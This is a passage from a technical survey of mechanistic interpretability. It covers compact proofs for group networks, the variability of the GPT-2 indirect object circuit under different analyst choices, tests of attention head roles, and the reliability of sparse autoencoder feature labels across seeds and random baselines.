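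The bound fell because the description of attention is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for the worst effect each error could have. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be higher for networks that fitted the description more closely.

For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, which they call a verifier, that works as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
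2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a margin by which the right answer is sure to beat every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that favours a wrong answer.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

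With the combined account, the second step takes very little compute. In a network that follows the account exactly, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair and the verifier has to run the idealised network only once. With m neurons and n elements in the group, the whole check takes time proportional to m × n², compared with m × n³ for trying every pair.

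Here are the results for 100 networks trained on S5:

| Explanation used | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (every pair tried) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of 0% for the others. The team inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the combined account. In some, the neurons did not share the direction p. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so without the failed proofs, Wu and colleagues might well have claimed to understand all of them.

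They report no figures for a verifier based on the matrix account alone, only that they could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. This failure is unsurprising, because an account that leaves the ReLU step unexplained gives a verifier little information for proving a bound.

The 0% for cosets should not count heavily against Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues had to translate a rival explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They did try to be fair by training networks without biases for this test, because biases would have overwhelmed the bound. In general, a high bound obtained with little computation is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

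### What a bound leaves open

A compact proof is the most demanding check described so far, because it covers every input in the task and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. An intervention tests only particular changes, and a probe tests only particular inputs. An auditor with the weights can rerun the program and check the argument without trusting the analyst's choice of examples. The method also penalises explanations that are effectively lookup tables, such as the unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, because checking a table entry by entry would save little or no computation.

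But a high bound does not prove that an explanation is the only true one. In the four-number task, the less detailed explanation gave the higher bound, so the bound means little without knowing how much computation the proof needs. Mathematically equivalent descriptions would support the same proof, so the proof gives no reason to describe the network in terms of cosets rather than matrices. A bound on accuracy also tests the intermediate steps only through their effect on the answer. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) instead sets out axioms that an explanation should satisfy as its steps are combined, and applies them to a modular addition network and a small transformer that solves logic problems.

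A more serious limitation for safety auditing is that the proof needs an exact definition of success. Multiplying shuffles has such a definition, but nobody has one for the claim "this activation means that the model suspects a test", so the verifier has no quantity to bound.

The method has also been slow to scale. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, but the proofs by Gross's and Wu's teams concern one-layer networks trained on a single task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability in general as hard to scale and lacking a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

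The main technical obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, every error was small. But to prove a bound, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound worthless. They expect the same problem across the layers of deeper networks, where there may be no short explanation of why errors don't build up. As one remedy, they suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, though this would no longer give a guarantee.

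## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: what happens when the analyst's choices vary

The compact proofs in the previous section concern one-layer networks. For a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers usually test a circuit by intervening on the model. They choose what to intervene on, what to replace it with and how to score the result, and each choice can change the conclusion. A circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates this effect because several teams have examined it with different choices.

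The circuit is for indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences like this from 15 templates. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. The team measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

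### Finding the circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A standard way to find out which heads matter is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, such as the sentence above, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which should continue with "John".
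3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run, then

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the component restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. If LD is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run (invented figures), the effect is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

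Wang and colleagues developed a more selective version called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes carry out the main steps:

- Duplicate Token Heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared.
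- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other classes, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, detect the repeated name in a different way. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name when the regular Name Movers are missing.

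### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on every head outside it, averaging over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average for the whole model. For a set of heads K, let C∖K and M∖K be the circuit and the model without K. The team proposed three criteria:

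- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness requires this to remain true when the same heads are missing from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit.
- Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some situation, so there should be a K for which also removing v makes a clear difference to F(C∖K).

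The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. But removing all the Name Movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore be faithful while omitting heads that the model would use if others failed.

The completeness test is meant to expose such omissions, but there are too many possible sets K to try them all. The full circuit did well when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

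The circuit still helped predict an error. Because it relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John.

### Where the 87% comes from

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads an analyst finds. They compared replacing the repeated name with adding random noise to the vector that represents it, and counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three Name Movers by replacing the name. With noise, they detected two S-Inhibition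 Heads and no Name Movers, but also a Duplicate Token Head that they missed with replacement. Noise also made another head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the name because they suspect that noise disrupts the model by producing activations it never normally encounters.

Testing a finished circuit involves even more choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six, including whether to ablate heads or the connections between them (edges), what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token position. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the circuit in GPT-2 small, some scores exceeded 100% and others were below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described specific edges at specific positions, but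 tested whole heads. The test that best matches their description gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences also gave a higher score than dividing the circuit's average by the whole model's.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so they knew how it worked. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, but replacing its activation with one from another input preserves it, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. In GPT-2, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever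 makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation is appropriate if the analyst takes that for granted. An auditor should settle what the circuit is meant to include before comparing two scores.

Scores for individual sentences varied far more, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect, which is sometimes close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21 (invented figures), the score is 2,100% even though the two differ by only 0.2. The effect of wording is more worrying. In their study of how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, two groups of sentence templates led to circuits with almost no edges in common. They conclude that it may be impossible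 to find one circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task.

Even with the method and circuit size held fixed, the circuit with the better faithfulness score can be the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of automatically discovered circuits on fourteen tasks. The worse circuit scored higher on a common measure of faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

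### Several circuits for one behaviour

A perfect score would not show which circuit is right either, because several circuits can have one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to try every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the activations. That makes about 45,500 explanations in all.

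They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as in causal abstraction. They tested only two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways in total. These matches used only groups of neurons in a tiny network, without the very flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues' false matches required.

The problem got worse in larger networks. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

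If an engineer only wants to predict or control the model's behaviour, any explanation that allows this may be enough. Having several explanations matters more if an auditor has to say which algorithm a system uses.

Different circuits may also be different samples of the same mechanism, so finding two different lists of edges is not enough to show that there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare in the training data, but circuits found with rare tokens generally also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their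 tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished them.

### When the circuit becomes a regulatory statement

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) says that a discovered circuit depends on both the model and the procedure used to find it, and that researchers rarely report how stable their circuits are. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured what this instability would mean for an official filing, asking whether two competent analysts who based the technical documentation required by the EU AI Act on a circuit would file the same statement. The Act requires this documentation from providers of high-risk systems. Annex IV asks for "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and for an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the outputs,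 though neither passage mentions circuits.

The study uses GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varies seven choices, or axes. Every option comes from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method for finding important edges | 7 |
| What replaces an ablated activation | 7 |
| Source of the corrupted sentences | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
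| Version of the prompt | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sentences | 5 |

Only five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted sentences, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 18,480 specifications in total. One edge-finding method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program converted into a statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components are involved. For example, the statement might be that a small number of components in the late layers produce the behaviour. Mahale committed to the program and the decision rules before the main run.

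The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N specifications produce statements and n_c of them produce statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − [sum over c of n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

The modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common statement. Mahale calls a statement filable at tolerance α if its modal share is at least 1 − α.

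Suppose three of five analysts say A, one says B and one says C. The sum is 3 × 2 + 0 + 0 = 6, and N(N − 1) is 20, so the flip rate is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. Counting pairs gives the same rate, since only three of the ten pairs of analysts agree, all on A. The modal share is 3/5 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 required by a tolerance of 20%, so statement A is not filable.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%, well below the 80% that the study's loosest tolerance requires. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in the early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, contradicted it by attributing the same behaviour to a few components, mostly in the late layers. Mahale also wrote a simpler statement for people affected by an automated decision, who have a right to an explanation under the Act. It had only two possible versions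 but still flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

Agreeing on one choice in advance still leaves the flip rate high. The metric had the largest effect, but the flip rate was 59.4% even when both analysts used the same metric. It stayed above 70% when they agreed on any other single choice. Circuit size had a larger effect than any of these choices, but it is a result of the analysis and not one of the seven choices. The table compares the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes.

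| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, so they do contain information about the model. Random circuits appear more stable in the first row because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement. Still, analysts with circuits of equal size would disagree in more than a quarter of cases about which layers matter.

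### How far to trust the 73.2%

The circuits themselves had little in common, with the median pair sharing 4% of all the edges in either circuit. Some of this low overlap is due to size alone. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit cannot overlap with a 10,000-edge circuit by more than 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs combined these two sizes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helps predict which ones another got right. This makes it hard to argue that the circuits are interchangeable, but it does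 not prove that they use different mechanisms. Two circuits that share a mechanism could make different mistakes because the analysts disrupted the rest of the model in different ways.

The smallest circuits were right on only about half of the sentences. A careful analyst would probably not file an explanation based on such a circuit, so 73.2% may overstate the disagreement to expect in practice. Disagreement would remain without the smallest circuits, since those with 2,000 edges still had a flip rate of 57%. At 5,000 edges and above, the disagreement disappeared, but only because every circuit produced the same statement.

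The study has other important limits. It is a single-author preprint about one task in one small, old model. The threshold discarded 52% of the specifications overall, but 78% of those that used one metric and almost none of those that used another, so the second metric accounts for half of the remaining results instead of a quarter. Mahale has planned a replication on a small Pythia model but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026. The 73.2% is therefore best read as a result about this grid of choices, not as an estimate for circuit discovery in general.

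Filability is a useful criterion because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analyst is right. But it measures only agreement, so random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass with a modal share of 100%, although they explain nothing. The filer also declares which choices count as defensible, and could leave out those that change the answer. Even the loosest tolerance allows substantial disagreement. With many specifications and a modal share of exactly 80%, at least 32% of pairs of specifications would disagree, which is more than the 20% that Mahale treats as too unstable elsewhere in the study.

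### Does an attention head do what its name suggests?

Calling a head a "Name Mover" is a claim about what the head does, as well as a claim that it belongs to the circuit. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined the evidence for claims about what heads do in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The usual evidence is that removing a head damages the behaviour, that a probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and that restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a more demanding test. If a head's activation carries an instruction to add, moving that activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

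In one example, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B was given prompts about adding and subtracting clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but the rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Despite the apparent transfer, the activation seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the operation itself.

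In total, Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads where restoring activations during the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may miss some real effects. Quirke checked this with an activation pattern already known to carry a task. The pattern raised the success rate from 27% to 80% in a prompt that did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A failed transfer therefore leaves the claimed role unproven rather than refuted.

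Some roles in the indirect object circuit have stronger support. Wang and colleagues claimed that the heads that detect the repeated name pass on its position, not the name itself. To test this, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that carried a different position signal. The logit difference fell almost as much as when they intervened on the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

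## Labels for features in sparse autoencoders: seeds, random networks and shared dictionaries

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for researchers to name and test by hand. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. Anyone who trusts a label therefore relies on both the training that produced the feature and the automatic procedure that named it.

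### From training to a label

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as x̂, a sum of directions from its dictionary, each multiplied by an entry of the list f. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise a loss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version, which averages the following over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

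The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. A high λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Training usually keeps every dictionary direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

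Neither version rewards a feature for having a meaning. Researchers hope the most compact description of the activations will also use the concepts the model uses.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for labelling features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 short passages with the active tokens marked to Llama 3.1 70B and asked what the passages had in common. One answer began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200.

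### Scoring a label

To find out whether such a label is any good, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method in 2023 that researchers now call simulation. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron is active and proposes a label.
2. Given only the label and a passage, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron is at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

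Simulation is expensive, so researchers have usually scored only a few passages per feature, all of which activate it. A label that is much too broad can do well on this test. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier and include passages that don't activate the feature. In detection scoring, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model classifies the marks as fitting the label or not. With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

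The scores agree only moderately with human judgment. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Some papers report accuracy, while others report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random silent one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses AUC for detection, and its simulation prompt calls for one number per text instead of one per token. Its main claim is that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores.

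A label can look better than it is. Suppose a feature activates on words for going back, such as "return", "retreat" and "regression". The explainer receives only the passages with the strongest activations, which all contain "return", and labels the feature "the word 'return'". A scorer then uses this label to predict which passages activate the feature, from a set of 100 that do and 100 that don't (all figures are invented). It picks 42 passages, and 40 of them are correct.

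- Precision, the share of yes answers that are right, is 40/42, or 95%.
- Recall, the share of activating passages that the label finds, is 40/100, or 40%.

If the test had used only the strongest activations, recall would have been 100%, and the test would not have revealed the 60 missed passages. Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real features. Labels based on the strongest activations were better at excluding passages where the feature was inactive but missed more of the weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

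The 95% precision is also misleading for an auditor who wants to use the label as a detector, because real text doesn't contain equal numbers of activating and silent passages. If the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary passages contain 100 activating ones, and the label matches 40 of them. At the same 2% false alarm rate, it also matches about 2,000 silent passages, so its precision falls to about 2%.

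### Labels that fail on other text

Even a label with good precision and recall may hold only for the dataset used to produce it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that neurons in the language model BERT seemed to stand for one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a similar failure for sparse autoencoders, where a "refusal" feature identified from chat conversations did not generalise to web text. They explain how this can happen with a hypothetical dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit a neuron equally well, and only text from outside that dataset can show which is right.

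The choice of text also affects which features get a label at all. Paulo and colleagues examined a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. With short contexts, 15% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1% in a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data.

A good score is weak evidence of what a feature does to the model's output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and found that even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and predicted the effects of interventions poorly or not at all. A feature with a low score can also have an effect that is easy to describe. One Gemma feature has a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description covers the text on which it is active, but activating it makes the model write words related to reputation. Paulo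 and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between a feature's fuzzing score and a separate score for how easily its effects can be described. A low fuzzing score may therefore mean that the labeller should have described the feature's effects on the output instead of the text that activates it.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to fix because the fault is in the feature rather than its label. For example, a dictionary might contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". We would expect both to activate on "lion", but the first may not.

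This happens because the loss penalises feature activations. Suppose that the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for everything else about lions. Using two features, each with an activation of 1, gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" feature that points halfway between the two vectors also reconstructs the sum perfectly, but with an activation of √2 and so a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that has absorbed the information about the first letter.

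An auditor who checks the passages on which the general feature is active would find that they all contain words starting with L, so the label would look accurate. But a monitor built on the feature would miss every occurrence of "lion". With a safety-relevant label such as "deception", the monitor could miss the specific kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

### Changing only the random seed

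The seed sets an autoencoder's random starting values before training. If the resulting dictionary lists the features that the model really uses, training with a different seed should produce the same list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the seed affects which features an autoencoder learns. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Each feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, they paired the two autoencoders' features one to one so that the average cosine between paired vectors was as high as possible. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.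 They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the overlap.

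Some features with good labels did not recur across seeds. One feature had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Features found with more seeds had higher label scores on average, but many found with only one seed also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

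Earlier work was more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and other researchers found that over 90% of features in GPT-2 recurred. Paulo and Belrose point out that those studies used smaller dictionaries and trained autoencoders with the penalty in the loss above instead of TopK. They also found more overlap when they used that penalty.

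### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Another way to check labels is to apply the same labelling method to a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the parts that convert tokens to and from vectors. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

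They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and computed fuzzing scores for the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

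This result can arise because, as in the French example, a random network still preserves information about its input tokens. A feature that is active only on the token "percent" can therefore exist in a random network, and "the word 'percent'" is a correct label for it. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

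A high average score was therefore no evidence that the model had learned the concepts named in the labels, though the labels may still have been accurate. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks.

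Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with the dictionary directions fixed at random values, or with random values determining what activated each feature. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table compares representative scores for these baselines with those for ordinary autoencoders.

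| Measure | Ordinary training | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe for a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction, with 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for doing no better than the average activation.

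The milder baseline, which produced the closest matches on reconstruction and editing, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The milder baseline could therefore still learn a lot. Autoencoders with fixed directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. Even so, their best feature for a concept predicted it about as well as an ordinary autoencoder's did, because one of more than 73,000 features is likely to match a concept by chance.

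The team also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with a mostly wrong dictionary. They trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

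### Measuring and raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the seed results are a reason to improve training and not to give up on finding consistent features. They want researchers to report how well dictionaries from separate runs agree. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity:

consistency = (1/n) × the highest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over all one-to-one pairings

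Here n is the number of features in each dictionary, and aᵢ and bⱼ are their directions. If the best pairing of three features has similarities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the consistency is 0.8.

Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, the same model in which Paulo and Belrose found 42% of features shared. Both figures can be right, because the 42% is the share of features that pass a threshold, not an average. But the choice of measure does not seem to explain the whole difference, since 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionary was also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and was trained on the residual stream instead of the output of a single component. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is an achievable score rather than a typical one for published dictionaries.

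They argue that sparsity can force two dictionaries to agree. The dictionaries can differ only in the order and scale of their features if exactly k features are active at a time, the reconstruction is perfect, different sparse combinations always produce different activations, and the data are varied enough. Real autoencoders do not reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Consistency also depends on how common a feature is. The rarest features in the Pythia dictionary had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common. This is a drawback for safety auditing, where the behaviour of interest may be rare. However, pairs of features with similar directions also had similar labels. A language model rated label similarity at 8.28 out of 10 for the pairs with the most similar directions, and at 1.71 for those with the least similar.

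Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent across seeds than standard ones, which use a sparsity penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. A larger experiment by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), supports Paulo and Belrose and also explains some of the instability. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and 16,384 features each. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. With the standard penalty and similar sparsity, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the autoencoder explained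 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

Many of the unstable features seem to describe the same thing in different ways. Similarly, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west. Both systems cover the same plane, although none of their axes match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one seed covered much the same part of activation space as those from another. They then reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features shared a plane and 80 did not. The 80 recurred almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who doesn't find a feature in a second dictionary should therefore check whether a combination of other features contains the same information.

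Removing unstable features affected GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. The labels of unstable features were also more often about word fragments. But unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and a small effect on average loss doesn't rule out a large effect on a rare behaviour.

The same team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still get high detection scores. Recurrence across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which label scores had failed to do. The team also made dictionaries more consistent by collecting features from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often and training briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary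 one and explained about as much variance.

### One dictionary for everyone

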